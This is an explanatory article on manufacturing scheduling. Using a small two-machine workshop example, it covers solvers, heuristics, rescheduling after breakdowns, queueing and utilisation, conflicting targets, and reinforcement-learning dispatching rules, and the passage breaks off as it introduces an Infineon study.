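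Six orders are easy to check by hand, but the two machines can run the jobs in different orders, which makes 36 combinations. With n jobs that each visit m machines, there are (n!)^m combinations. Ten jobs give about 13 trillion on two machines and about 4 × 10^65 on ten. The either-or rule causes this growth, because every pair of operations that share a machine adds a choice. The largest problems that Albrecht and colleagues tackled have 100 jobs and 1,000 machines, and therefore 4.95 million such pairs.

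The job-shop problem is also NP-hard. In practice, this means no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best schedule in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Solvers therefore either rule out large groups of schedules without checking each one, or accept a good schedule without proof that it is the best.

### Constraint programming

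A constraint programming solver keeps a range of possible start times for each operation and removes the times that would break a rule. This step is called propagation, and in the workshop it is enough to find the best schedule.

Suppose the jobs have to finish by hour 13. The drill has 12 hours of work, and no job can reach it before hour 1 because the shortest cutting operation takes an hour. The drill must therefore start at hour 1 and run without a break. Only C can arrive by then, so C goes first on both machines and leaves the drill at hour 5. If B were cut next, it would not reach the drill until hour 6, leaving the drill idle for an hour. So A must follow C, and B comes last.

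In larger problems, propagation usually stops before it has fixed every operation. The solver then tries a choice, such as putting job 7 before job 12 on some machine, and works out the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, it goes back and tries the opposite. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) describes how CP-SAT, a free solver from Google, turns such deductions into logical rules that exclude similar dead ends later. CP-SAT also has a constraint, NoOverlap, that covers all the operations on one machine. With it, the solver can consider the machine's whole workload, as in the argument about the drill, and eliminate more start times than it could by comparing operations two at a time.

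Constraint programming works very well on small problems. *Exact SAT and Constraint Programming for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) tested several solvers on job shops with a limit on electrical power. With 10 jobs and 40 operations, IBM's constraint programming solver proved its schedules optimal in less than 25 seconds. Two solvers that use integer programming, which expresses the either-or rule through yes-or-no variables in linear inequalities, reached the one-hour limit on several problems. One found no feasible schedule for three of the largest.

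### Heuristic search

Heuristic search starts with a complete schedule and keeps changing it. Suppose the workshop's software starts with the order B, A, C, which takes 18 hours, and can swap neighbouring jobs. Swapping B and A gives A, B, C, which takes 15 hours. The two possible swaps from there give schedules of 18 and 15 hours, so a search that accepts only improvements stops at 15 hours, two hours longer than the best schedule. A search that also accepts equally good schedules can move to A, C, B and then to C, A, B, which takes 13 hours.

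Practical methods therefore accept some changes that don't immediately improve the schedule. Simulated annealing accepts a worse schedule with a probability that falls as the search goes on. Tabu search makes the best change available, even if that lengthens the schedule, and temporarily forbids changes that would undo recent ones.

Heuristics can also exploit the structure of a problem. In the 100-job problems that Albrecht and colleagues studied, the machines stand idle about 90% of the time, while each job is in process almost continuously. A program written by a language-model agent exploited this by setting a target makespan and giving every operation a window of start times that would let its job meet the target. With a target of 13 hours, for example, job B has seven hours of work and six hours to spare, so its drilling must start between hour 5 and hour 11. The program first let operations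 overlap on the machines, then shifted them within their windows until none overlapped. After each success, it lowered the target and started again.

On ten problems of this size, with 16 processor cores and 30 minutes per run, the program's schedules averaged 0.53% longer than the theoretical minimum. On the same computer, schedules from two commercial solvers, IBM's CP Optimizer and Hexaly, averaged 3.79% and 3.30% longer. However, the advantage of a specialised program depends on the problem. Another program from the same study, designed for plants where two vehicles carry the jobs, did worse than a method using CP Optimizer on 20 of 21 problems in which processing took much longer than travel.

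General-purpose solvers have different strengths too. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) summarises a comparison of four of them on 332 job-shop problems. CP Optimizer and OptalCP, another commercial solver, proved their schedules optimal for the most problems, while Hexaly found the best schedules for very large problems. A plant choosing a solver will therefore learn more from a trial on its own orders than from a ranking.

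### What a solver's bound guarantees

A lower bound is a makespan that no feasible schedule can beat. Job A needs nine hours even if it never waits, so the workshop's makespan has a lower bound of nine hours. The cutter has nine hours of work, and whichever job leaves it last still needs at least two hours of drilling, which raises the bound to 11. The drill has 12 hours of work and cannot start before hour 1, which raises it to 13. The order C, A, B takes exactly 13 hours, so it is optimal and the solver can stop.

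Solvers report the remaining distance as a gap, (makespan − bound) / bound. The order A, B, C has a gap of 2/13, or 15%. A solver that had found only the nine-hour bound would report a gap of 44% for the optimal schedule. The planner therefore cannot tell from a large gap alone whether the schedule is poor or the bound is weak. A small gap is more informative, since a gap of 2% means that no schedule could be more than about 2% shorter.

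Bounds can also reveal mistakes. *Exact SAT and Constraint Programming for Job Shop Scheduling* lists seven problems for which an earlier study had reported makespans below the proven optimum, in one case 298 when the optimum was 343. Either the earlier schedules broke a rule or the earlier study used different data. Albrecht and colleagues ran published schedules through a separate checking program and found two that assigned an operation to a machine that could not perform it. Such checks take little computation, because testing whether a schedule is feasible is much easier than finding a good one.

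A schedule proven optimal is optimal only for the model and durations used to compute it. If drilling A takes seven hours instead of six, the schedule ends at hour 14. If the model omits a constraint, such as one operator having to attend both machines, the schedule may be impossible to carry out. Three per cent of a 13-hour schedule is about 23 minutes, which is small compared with the 40% average error in the valve maker's predicted production rates. Many plants may gain more from better data than from a better solver.

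### When the cutter breaks down

The workshop's cutter fails at hour 4, just before it is due to start on B. C is on the drill until hour 5, and A is next in line. The technician expects the repair to take four hours.

If the planner waits, the cutter works on B from hour 8 to 13 and the drill finishes it at hour 15. The workshop also has a slower backup cutter that needs seven hours for B, including set-up. If the backup cutter starts at once, B reaches the drill at hour 11, just as A leaves it, and the makespan stays at 13. Because the planner can choose between machines, this is a flexible job-shop problem.

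If the repair takes only one hour, waiting also gives 13. The cutter works on B from hour 5 to 10, and B still has to wait an hour for the drill. Moving B to the backup cutter would have saved no time, and somebody would have set up a second machine for nothing. In general, if the repair takes R hours, waiting gives a finishing time of

max(13, 11 + R).

The break-even point is a two-hour repair, because in the original schedule B would have waited two hours at the drill anyway. Pinedo calls a schedule robust if a random disturbance doesn't force major changes. The workshop's schedule is robust to short failures of the cutter but not of the drill. The drill has no idle time after hour 1, so every hour it loses delays the finish by an hour.

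The right choice therefore depends on the estimate of the repair time, and a single average can mislead. Suppose the repair is equally likely to take one hour or four. The average is 2.5 hours, for which the formula gives 13.5. But waiting gives either 13 or 15, which averages 14. A solver that uses only the average repair time will make waiting look half an hour better than it is.

Some scheduling systems have no estimate of how long a repair will take. *Improving Just-in-Time Delivery Performance of IoT-Enabled Flexible Manufacturing Systems* (2020) describes one that Yao, Alkan and colleagues built for a full-scale test line at the University of Warwick. It computes new schedules for machines and vehicles after a breakdown, and the only status it receives for each machine is "available" or "not available". This is enough to start a recalculation, but not to decide whether waiting for the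 repair would be better.

The trigger is the rule for when to reschedule. An event-driven trigger starts rescheduling after every breakdown or rush order, and a periodic one does so at fixed times, such as the start of each shift. Many plants could sensibly combine the two. A threshold prevents rescheduling for trivial events. *Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information* (2025) estimates which operations can no longer recover from a disturbance and reschedules only when their share of all operations passes a limit. With a simple threshold, the workshop would not reschedule for a cutter failure at hour 4 that is likely to last less than two hours.

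### What stays frozen

A new schedule cannot move work that has already started, such as C on the drill, because operations run without interruption. Plants often also freeze work that is about to start, because people have fetched the material and fitted the tools. If the workshop freezes all starts in the next two hours, A keeps its place on the drill at hour 5.

B's cutting was due to start at hour 4, so a two-hour freeze would also cover it. The cutter is broken, so the software has to release B from the freeze to find a feasible schedule. A freeze rule needs an exception for operations on a failed machine.

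*APEX* (2026), a scheduling model that language-model agents can operate, was tested with both kinds of instruction on a small problem with a makespan of 4,800 seconds. Freezing every start scheduled before 1,800 seconds left the makespan unchanged. Making one machine unavailable for the first 2,400 seconds raised it to 6,300 seconds. This delay was 900 seconds shorter than the outage, so a schedule can absorb part of a stoppage.

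A plant is most likely to carry out the earliest part of a schedule as planned, since later changes will mostly affect later work. *DyRo-MCTS* (2025) uses this to argue that two schedules with the same total lateness can differ in how easy they are to adjust. A schedule that keeps machines busy early gets more work done before the next rush order arrives than one that leaves them idle, and the idle time cannot be recovered.

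### Shifting, local repair and full recomputation

The simplest response to a disruption is a right shift, which keeps every job on its machine and in its order but starts the affected operations later. Full rescheduling computes a new schedule for all remaining operations. Partial rescheduling, or local repair, changes only some of them.

A fourth job, D, makes the differences clearer. It needs two hours of cutting and three of drilling, and it comes after B. Before the breakdown, D was scheduled to finish at hour 16. If the repair takes four hours, the three responses could look like this.

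| Response | Cutting | Drilling | Finish | Changes to the old schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right shift | B 8–13, D 13–15 | B 13–15, D 15–18 | 18 | Four later starts |
| Local repair | B 4–11 on the backup, D 9–11 | B 11–13, D 13–16 | 16 | One change of machine |
| Full recomputation | B 4–11 on the backup, D 8–10 | D 11–14, B 14–16 | 16 | One change of machine, three new start times, new order on the drill |

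The recomputed schedule is one of several that finish at hour 16. A solver that minimises only makespan may return any of them, including one that delivers B three hours later than necessary.

Speed matters too, because the planner needs an answer while the cutter is down. *Applying Local Rescheduling in Response to Schedule Disruptions* (Kuster, Jannach and Friedrich, 2009) compared the approaches on 480 computer-generated problems with 100, 300 or 1,000 activities. In each problem, one activity took twice as long as planned. The paper's local method first applies a right shift, which gives a feasible schedule immediately. It then improves the schedule within a narrow time window around the disruption, and widens the window in three steps until it covers the whole remaining schedule.

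In the workshop, the window would first cover hours 4 to 8, when the cutter is unavailable. The right shift has moved B's cutting to hours 8 to 13, so the method could move B to the backup cutter only after the window had grown to hour 13. That is quick with four jobs, but with hundreds of activities the solver saves a great deal of time by starting with a small window.

The table shows how much of the best known improvement over a right shift each approach achieved, on average, within a fixed time. The figures for local repair come from the best of three versions.

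| Activities | Full, 5 seconds | Local, 5 seconds | Full, 15 seconds | Local, 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 79% | 78% | 85% |
| 300 | 36% | 69% | 53% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 68% | 23% | 72% |

Full recomputation falls far behind local repair as the problem grows, but the test by Kuster and colleagues favoured repair. They started from schedules that were already optimal, and their objective penalised each schedule change three times as heavily as each time unit of lateness. They also used a 1.4 GHz laptop processor, so a current computer could recompute much larger schedules in the same time. Their results support trying local repair first when a schedule is large and time is short, but they don't show at what point a modern plant should switch to it.

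*CASCADE* (Bi, 2026) applies the idea of starting small without a central solver. A separate program represents each machine and mobile robot, and these programs negotiate by message, using optimisation rather than language models. When a machine fails, its program requests offers from a limited group of suitable machines nearby. The software accepts a new plan only if it is feasible and keeps both the departure from the old plan and the added risk within set limits. Otherwise, it widens the group. In the workshop, it would ask the backup cutter first and accept its offer to have B ready by hour 11.

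CASCADE replaces only the shortest affected sequence of steps. To fit in a new operation, it may shift at most one operation already in the schedule. If no machine can take the work, the problem goes to a central controller or a human manager.

Bi tested this in a simulated chip factory with 20 machines and six robots. CASCADE replanned faster than a central method and exchanged fewer messages, although messages were counted differently for the two methods. CASCADE damaged an average of 3.8 products per run when it also estimated the risk of each candidate plan, compared with 7.0 when it did not. Bi ran only five trials, and the starting schedule used about half of the factory's capacity, so idle machines were easy to find. A busier plant would have to widen the search more often. Bi also did not compare CASCADE with negotiation in a group of fixed size, so it is unclear how much the gradual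 widening contributes.

### Why frequent changes are costly

Instability from frequent schedule changes is usually called nervousness. Herrmann (2001), in *Improving Manufacturing System Performance through Rescheduling*, treats both the disruption to existing plans and the effort of computing a new schedule as drawbacks of rescheduling.

Suppose the workshop's system recomputes the schedule every time the technician revises the repair estimate. At hour 4 the estimate is four hours, and B goes to the backup cutter. At 4:30 the technician finds a blown fuse and expects to finish by hour 5. Running B on either cutter would now give a makespan of 13, and the solver happens to return a schedule with B back on the main cutter. At hour 5 the new fuse blows as well, and the estimate returns to hour 8. If B goes back to the backup cutter and starts again, it reaches the drill at hour 12 and the workshop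 finishes at 14. If the system had left B on the backup cutter at 4:30, the workshop would have finished at 13. Each new schedule was optimal for the latest estimate, but together they delayed the finish by an hour and added a set-up.

Schedule changes also affect people away from the machines. If the system swaps B and D on the drill, the worker who has fetched the fixture for B has to return it, and the driver due to collect B at hour 13 finds it unfinished. *A Variational Quantum Algorithm for Multi-Skill Project Scheduling* (2026) points out that workers expect predictable plans, so large, unnecessary changes make an optimised schedule less useful.

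The standard remedy is to add a penalty for changes to the objective:

cost = makespan + λ × number of changes

Here λ is the number of hours of makespan treated as equivalent to one change. The quantum paper represents each decision as 0 or 1 and penalises the squared difference between its new and old values. This is simple to compute because the result is 0 if the decision stays the same and 1 if it changes. The paper recommends a λ low enough to let the solver move work when necessary and high enough to prevent needless changes.

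The penalty works well if the workshop counts only changes of machine or order. With a one-hour repair, waiting scores 13 and the backup cutter scores 13 + λ, where lower is better, so any positive λ prevents the wasted set-up. With a four-hour repair, waiting scores 15 and the backup scores 13 + λ, so the job moves as long as λ is less than two hours. With four jobs, any positive λ makes the solver choose the local repair over the recomputed schedule that swaps B and D. But if λ were three hours, the workshop would keep B on the broken cutter and finish two hours late.

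The result also depends on what counts as a change. Kuster and colleagues set a penalty of three units for each change, including a later start, and one for each time unit of lateness. Suppose the jobs are due at hour 13. Waiting out the four-hour repair then has a penalty of 8, because two operations start later and the work ends two hours late, while using the backup cutter has a penalty of 3. With a one-hour repair, both options have a penalty of 3, since waiting delays one start and using the backup cutter changes one machine assignment. These penalties alone would not prevent the unnecessary set-up, so the planner would have to add a separate set-up cost, much as Kuster and colleagues added a cost for carrying out each activity.

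A single λ also penalizes a change to a job due in ten minutes as heavily as a change to one due next week, although the first may leave someone with the wrong tools and the second may affect nobody. Freezing near-term jobs, or setting a higher penalty for changing them, avoids this.

### How often to replan

Small variations in operation times seem to need little replanning. *BOLT* (2026) randomly lengthened or shortened every operation and transport time by up to 30% in simulation, then compared a plain right shift with replanning at fixed checkpoints. With the right shift, schedules from a learned policy, a dispatching method trained by trial and error, became 1.7% longer for products with 50 modules and 2.5% longer for products with 80. Schedules from a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate schedules by combining and altering them, became 2.3% and 3.1% longer. Replanning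 gave no measurable improvement over the right shift.

The workshop shows why this is plausible. If cutting B takes 30% longer, it ends at hour 10.5, and B still reaches the drill before A has left it, so there is no delay to repair. If drilling A takes 30% longer, the finish slips by 1.8 hours, but the drill has no spare time and no substitute, so no new order would help. With many operations, some delays and early finishes also cancel out.

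A breakdown, by contrast, creates one large delay that nothing cancels. So does a badly wrong duration, such as the sixfold overruns at Domel, which were far outside the 30% that BOLT tested. In experiments by Kuster and colleagues, where one activity took twice as long as planned, improving on a right shift also gave clear gains.

Together, these results favour replanning when a delay passes a threshold rather than at fixed intervals. A plant would handle everyday variation by shifting operations later, and run the solver again only when a delay exceeds the slack and an alternative exists, such as a backup machine. The simulations behind these results left out much of the disruption that schedule changes cause, such as confused staff and missed collections, so they may still overstate the value of replanning. *A framework for production rescheduling in sociotechnical manufacturing environments*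 (2016), based on long observation in two industrial settings, also found a gap between theory and practice in how plants handle unforeseen events.

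## Utilisation, queues and the choice of target

Idle time can be waste or useful slack, depending mainly on how irregular the work is and which machine is idle. In the workshop, the cutter had enough idle time to absorb a short breakdown, and the drill had none. A manager who looked only at utilisation would prefer the drill's record and treat the cutter's idle time as waste.

### Why queues grow before a machine is full

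Jobs usually reach a machine at uneven intervals and take different amounts of time. When several arrive together, some must wait, and when none arrive, the machine stands idle. The lost time can't be used later, so queues form even if the machine has enough capacity on average.

In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait at a single machine:

W ≈ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(ca² + cs²) / 2] × τ

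- W is the average time a job waits before the machine starts on it.
- ρ is utilisation, here the average processing time divided by the average time between arrivals.
- ca is the standard deviation of the times between arrivals, divided by their average.
- cs is the same ratio for processing times.
- τ is the average processing time.

The middle term measures variability. It equals 1 if arrival gaps and processing times both have a standard deviation as large as their average. For one-hour jobs, the formula gives these waits:

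| Utilisation | Average wait, variability 1 | Average wait, variability 0.5 | Jobs waiting, variability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 hours | 3.2 |
| 90% | 9 hours | 4.5 hours | 8.1 |
| 95% | 19 hours | 9.5 hours | 18.1 |

Raising utilisation from 90% to 95% increases output by less than 6% but more than doubles the wait. If arrivals and processing times were perfectly regular, the variability term would be zero and the machine could run almost continuously without a queue, so idle time would be waste.

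Less downtime also shortens queues, a benefit that output figures miss. Suppose a mill is available for 20 hours a day and has 18 hours of work. Its utilisation is 90% and, by the formula, one-hour jobs wait nine hours. If breakdowns take an hour a day, the same work has to fit into 19 hours. Utilisation rises to 94.7% and the wait to 18 hours, although the mill still finishes 18 hours of work a day. Breakdowns also add variability, which lengthens the wait further.

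*Challenges in using the Kingman Equation for Prediction and Validation* (Rükgauer and Fabeck, 2020) compares the formula with simulations. In the most accurate simulation, the average queue was within 4% of the predicted length at utilisations of 90% or more. At 50% utilisation it was 0.15 jobs, against a prediction of 0.17. But the formula describes a long-run average. With a job arriving every ten minutes at 90% utilisation, the simulated average settled only after about 200,000 minutes, or 139 days of continuous running. A plant whose orders change every month may never reach that average, so the formula is better for estimating how a higher load affects queues than for predicting next week's queue.

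A scheduling system can shorten queues without lowering utilisation if it releases work to the shop floor more evenly, which reduces the variability of the times between arrivals (ca). Some of that gain may be only apparent, because orders held back in the software are still waiting, just not in the queue at the machine.

Shorter average processing times do not guarantee shorter queues either. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a formula of the same form to people who review AI output. In its example, a manual task takes one hour and varies little. With AI the average falls to 51 minutes, but a few tasks come back with errors and take much longer. If six tasks arrive every ten hours, the average wait is about 50 minutes with manual work and an hour with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than roughly 7.6 tasks arrive every ten hours, because the manual queue is then close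 enough to overload that the time saved outweighs the added variability. The example is a model, not field data, but proposals awaiting a planner's approval also form a queue.

### Bottlenecks and the machines around them

Suppose a saw cuts blanks for a mill. The saw can cut 60 an hour, and the mill, the plant's bottleneck, can machine 50. In an eight-hour shift the mill needs 400 blanks, which the saw can cut in 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the saw runs all shift, its utilisation rises from 83% to 100%, and it cuts 80 more blanks than the mill can use. After five shifts the surplus is 400 blanks, a whole shift's work for the mill, and the plant has shipped no extra parts.

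Some of that stock is useful. With 50 blanks in front of the mill, the saw can stop for an hour without the mill running out of work, and the saw's spare capacity of ten blanks an hour then rebuilds the stock in five hours. Without spare capacity, the saw could never catch up. If the mill stops for an hour, the plant makes 50 fewer parts unless it adds working time. Eliyahu Goldratt popularised this reasoning in his 1984 novel *The Goal*, in which the hero searches for the bottleneck by looking for the biggest pile of unfinished work.

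Rükgauer and Fabeck warn that queues fluctuate so much that a single look at them can mislead. The bottleneck can also move. Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*, followed 22 lots of wafers through a Seagate plant for 61 days in 2025. A deposition step was the main constraint for most of the first 40 days, and an inspection step took its place in the last 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the lots may have reached inspection later in their route, in which case the shift reflects the sample rather than a change in the plant.

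The average lot took 23.4 days, of which 20.2% was processing. Halving the wait at the deposition step, which ranked first on a conventional bottleneck score, would have cut the total time by an estimated 3.0%, compared with 7.2% for the inspection step, which ranked 44th. These estimates subtract half the recorded wait, but a lot that leaves inspection sooner may wait longer at the next step. They also don't cover how many lots the plant can make. Adding capacity at a lightly loaded inspection step may speed up deliveries without raising output, so a plant has to decide which of the two it wants before it looks for its bottleneck.

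### Targets that work against each other

Kröger, Buschermöhle and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario*, simulated a line that paints products in four colours and must clean a spray booth at each colour change. They compared a rule that always takes the product due first with rules that take the one needing the least cleaning once a minimum number of products are waiting.

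| Rule | Set-up time per product | Deviation from due date | Unfinished products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest due date | 83.2 | 1,489 | 72.9 |
| Least cleaning, at least 5 waiting | 50.2 | 1,112 | 61.5 |
| Least cleaning, at least 30 waiting | 40.2 | 6,283 | 180.2 |

Of the three rules, the one with the longest wait for products had the lowest set-up time and by far the worst deliveries. The due-date rule was worse at meeting due dates than the rule that waited for five products, probably because it used so much capacity for cleaning. One of two learned policies in the same study had the smallest deviation of all, 940, but it left about 145 products unfinished, against 54 for the other, and unfinished products can't count as late because they have no completion date.

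Minimising makespan can conflict with meeting delivery dates too. Balatsos, Liakos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data-Driven Production Scheduling in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, scheduled 84 real jobs from a plant that makes tablets and capsules. When the solver minimised makespan alone, the schedule took 18.09 days and 48 jobs were late. When it minimised makespan plus the total number of days by which jobs were late, the schedule took 18.50 days, about ten hours longer, and 37 jobs were late. With 30 jobs, the same change cut the number of late jobs from 11 to seven without increasing makespan.

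No schedule could have eliminated all of the lateness. The latest job finished 176 days after its due date in an 18-day schedule, so it was already more than five months overdue when the schedule began.

### Weights and limits

Balatsos and colleagues added total lateness and makespan without weights to avoid arbitrary settings, but a plain sum still weights the two goals. Total lateness came to 1,559 days and makespan to 18.5, so makespan made up about 1% of the score. They also tried average lateness, which makes the two goals roughly equal in size. That version returned a schedule with 18.67 days of makespan and 18.69 of average lateness, a total of 37.36. The schedule from the first version has a lower total on the same measure, 37.06, so the solver, which stopped after two hours, had missed a better schedule. Differences between the results for different targets can therefore come partly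 from stopping the solver before it finds the best schedule.

A common way to put goals of different sizes on a comparable scale is to divide each goal's value by the best the plant could reach by optimising that goal alone. *Resource-constrained Project Scheduling with Time-of-Use Energy Tariffs and Machine States* (2026) does this for makespan and energy cost and combines them with one weight, α. At α = 0 the solver minimises only makespan, and at α = 1 only energy cost. *A Negotiation-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Scheduling* (2025) uses four weights that add up to 1, for makespan, lateness, set-up and utilisation. Such weights reflect priorities only if the goals are on comparable scales.

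Weights have a less obvious drawback. Suppose electricity is cheaper in the evening and the workshop can choose between three schedules:

- finish at hour 13 with an energy cost of $200
- finish at hour 16 with an energy cost of $165
- finish at hour 18 with an energy cost of $120

The first schedule has the lowest total if the planner values an hour at more than $16, and the third has the lowest if the value is below $16. At exactly $16 those two tie at $408, while the middle schedule comes to $421. The middle schedule therefore never has the lowest total, whatever value the planner puts on an hour, although a planner with a lorry leaving at hour 16 may need that schedule.

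A planner can set a limit on one goal and optimise the other, for example by minimising energy cost provided that work ends by hour 16. *Refined Iterated Pareto Greedy for Energy-aware Hybrid Flowshop Scheduling with Blocking Constraints* (2025) repeats this with different limits to produce a list of compromises in which neither goal can improve without the other getting worse. A person can then see how the energy cost changes with the finishing time and choose from the list. However, a limit does not reward schedules that do better than it requires. If the target is 95% of orders on time, it is met whether the other 5% are a day late or a month late.

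### Unit cost at an American carmaker

The best-documented case of a misleading target involves managers rather than software. *Drivers and Consequences of Short-Term Production Decisions* (Brüggen, Krishnan and Sedatole, 2011) draws on interviews held in late 2006 with ten managers at one of the three big US carmakers. The company was using 56% of its capacity, and about half of its manufacturing costs were fixed. It spread those fixed costs over the cars it built and judged managers partly on cost per car.

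A target of lower cost per part rewards overproduction. If a plant has fixed costs of $1 million a month and spends another $100 on each part, 10,000 parts cost $200 each and 12,500 cost $180 each, which is 10% less. If the plant makes 12,500 but can sell only 10,000, it has spent an extra $250,000 on parts that nobody has ordered.

The carmaker's managers knew their sales forecasts were optimistic, and one told the researchers that "basically we talk ourselves into overproduction". Storage cost the company $343 million in 2006. The manager of transport and inventory said the cost of holding stock had risen tenfold in 2004, the year the company turned to cost cutting. Cars that had stood for 360 days cost $50 more each in warranty repairs than cars sold within 60 days.

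Brüggen and colleagues examined monthly data on 132 car models from 2005 and 2006. Each percentage point of excess capacity was associated with 0.49 points of production above forecast. Overproduction was associated with larger rebates, and larger rebates with lower scores in a survey of owners. These associations may not be causal, because carmakers had other reasons to keep building cars, such as avoiding layoffs.

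The policy is reasonable in one respect, because if wages are already committed, any car that sells for more than its remaining cost brings in money. Sedatole told the magazine CFO that this was very short-term thinking, because it ignores the cost of the extra stock. A scheduling system set to minimise cost per part would also favour producing extra stock, and could do so every shift.

### What the target leaves out

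A solver ignores anything missing from its model. Suppose two schedules have the same makespan, but one gives a setter five heavy tool changes in a row and the other spreads them over the day. A solver that minimises makespan without modelling fatigue ranks them equally, even though a tired setter works more slowly and makes more mistakes, which could also make the first schedule late.

Skills can disappear in a similar way. If the fastest setter always gets the difficult jobs, each schedule looks a little better, but nobody else learns to do those jobs. The problem becomes apparent when that setter is ill. Rotating the work would make this week's makespan slightly longer, so a planner who wants rotation has to add it as a rule.

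Spare capacity for rush orders is also left out, because the data don't include orders that have not arrived. *A Sliding-Window-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Assembly Flow Shop Scheduling* (2026) addresses this by giving a learned scheduler a "wait" action, so it can leave a machine free for urgent work. A target that penalises all idle time would discourage waiting, yet *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (2026) lists less idle time among the signals that can guide a learned scheduler towards a shorter makespan. A planner without a learned scheduler can get a similar effect by keeping part of the bottleneck's week unbooked until the day before.

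Workers' pace matters most where machines set it. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) summarises a study by Greenwood, Burtch and Ravindran of injury records from Amazon warehouses. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, the kind that keep people off work, but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. A company that counted only lost workdays would therefore have recorded a clear improvement. Workers in the warehouses with robots described less walking and lifting but more repetitive work, with expected picking rates two to three times higher in some cases.

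Amazon disputes the general picture, reporting that its recordable and lost-time incident rates were both lower at robotic sites than at other sites in 2022. Recordable incidents should include many of the non-severe injuries, so the two accounts conflict. However, the researchers' data cover 2016 to 2020, and Amazon's comparison does not show whether the two groups of sites handled similar goods.

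### How much slack to keep

A lean plant, one that tries to remove waste such as idle time and surplus stock, has good reason to run its machines hard, because they cost money whether or not they run. The carmaker's 56% utilisation was a real burden. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, an advocacy group, cites about 80% as a common benchmark for a healthy manufacturing sector. That benchmark is for whole industries, though, and is of little help in deciding how heavily to load one mill.

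A plant can compare the cost of spare capacity on one machine with the cost of waiting. If the machine costs $100 for every hour it is available and each job takes an hour, the machine cost per job is about $105 at 95% utilisation and $125 at 80%. With a variability term of 1, the average wait is 15 hours shorter at 80%, so the extra $20 per job is worthwhile if an hour's delay costs more than about $1.30 per job.

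Waiting often costs little for routine work. Tying up $10,000 of material at 10% interest a year costs about 11 cents an hour. A late-delivery penalty of $500 a day is about $21 an hour, which justifies a lot of spare capacity for orders in danger of missing their dates. If most orders are routine, the plant can run at high utilisation and let the few urgent ones go first. Once a large share of orders are urgent, priority stops helping because the urgent orders queue behind each other.

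Halving the variability strengthens the case for high utilisation, because the same $20 then saves only 7.5 hours and slack is worthwhile only if an hour's delay costs more than about $2.60. AllAboutLean, a website on lean manufacturing, advises plants to reduce variation and suggests lower utilisation where variability is high. A plant that copies a lean factory's utilisation but lacks its steady flow of work will have long queues and will not get the savings.

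The calculation applies to capacity that a plant has yet to buy or could still give up. Once the plant owns the machine, it pays the $100 an hour whether or not the machine runs. Making unneeded parts will not recover that money, but taking on paid work for other customers might.

Spare capacity also protects a plant against errors in its decision support system. At 80% utilisation, a machine that loses four hours to a bad schedule can catch up in about 20 hours of available time, because a fifth of its time is free. At 95%, catching up takes about 80 hours. If better scheduling lets a plant raise its load from 80% to 95%, the plant gains output but takes four times as long to recover from each mistake.

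## Dispatching rules learned by trial and error

When a machine becomes free, it needs its next job within seconds. A solver may take hours to schedule a large plant, and by then breakdowns and uneven processing times have changed conditions in the plant. Many plants therefore use dispatching rules, such as "earliest due date" or "first in, first out", to pick the next job from the queue. These rules are quick and easy to explain, but each uses only one or two facts about the jobs. Reinforcement learning searches for a better rule by trial and error, usually in a simulated plant.

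### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy makes the decisions. Each time a machine becomes free, the policy receives a description of the plant at that moment, called the state, which may list the waiting jobs with their due dates and processing times. It then chooses a job, which is called the action. The reward is a number that measures the result, for example the negative of the makespan. An episode is one complete simulated run, which may cover a shift or several weeks. The training program runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

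In the workshop with one cutter and one drill, a very small policy could give each waiting job a score and start the job with the highest:

score = a × cutting hours + b × drilling hours

With a = 0 and b = 1, the job with the longest drilling time goes first. The order is A, C, B, which takes 15 hours, two more than the best schedule. Training means finding better values for the weights a and b. Policies for real plants usually use a neural network instead of the formula, with many more weights, and it takes in more facts.

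### Policy gradients and evolution strategies

Policy-gradient training turns the scores into probabilities:

P(job i) = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all waiting jobs

At the start the scores of A, C and B are 6, 4 and 2, so the cutter takes A about 87% of the time, C 12% and B 2%. Because the choice is partly random, some episodes start with C, and these usually finish in 13 hours. That is faster than the policy's average of about 14.8 hours, so the training program makes their choices more likely. Episodes that start with B take 17 or 18 hours, so their choices become less likely. A popular version of this method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far one update can move the probabilities, so a few lucky episodes cannot change the policy drastically.

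The difficulty is working out which choices led to a good result. The workshop makes only a few choices per episode, but a chip plant may make thousands before the effect of any one of them shows up in deliveries.

Evolution strategies avoid this question by scoring whole episodes. The training program makes several copies of the policy, randomly changes the weights of each, runs an episode with each and starts the next round from the copies that did best. One round in the workshop might look like this.

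| a | b | Order | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 1 | A, C, B | 15 hours |
| −1 | 0.5 | C, A, B | 13 hours |
| 0.8 | 1 | A, B, C | 15 hours |
| 1 | −0.5 | B, A, C | 18 hours |

The next round would try variations around a = −1 and b = 0.5. Testing each copy takes a full episode, but the copies can run at the same time on separate processors. The method works poorly with very large neural networks, because random changes to so many weights seldom improve them all.

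### The Infineon study

In *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025), Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues tried both methods on three simulated chip plants. In such plants, silicon wafers travel in lots through hundreds of steps and return to the same machines many times. Two of the simulations, Minifab and SMT2020, are public test models. The third uses data from a real plant run by the chipmaker Infineon, which employs several of the authors.

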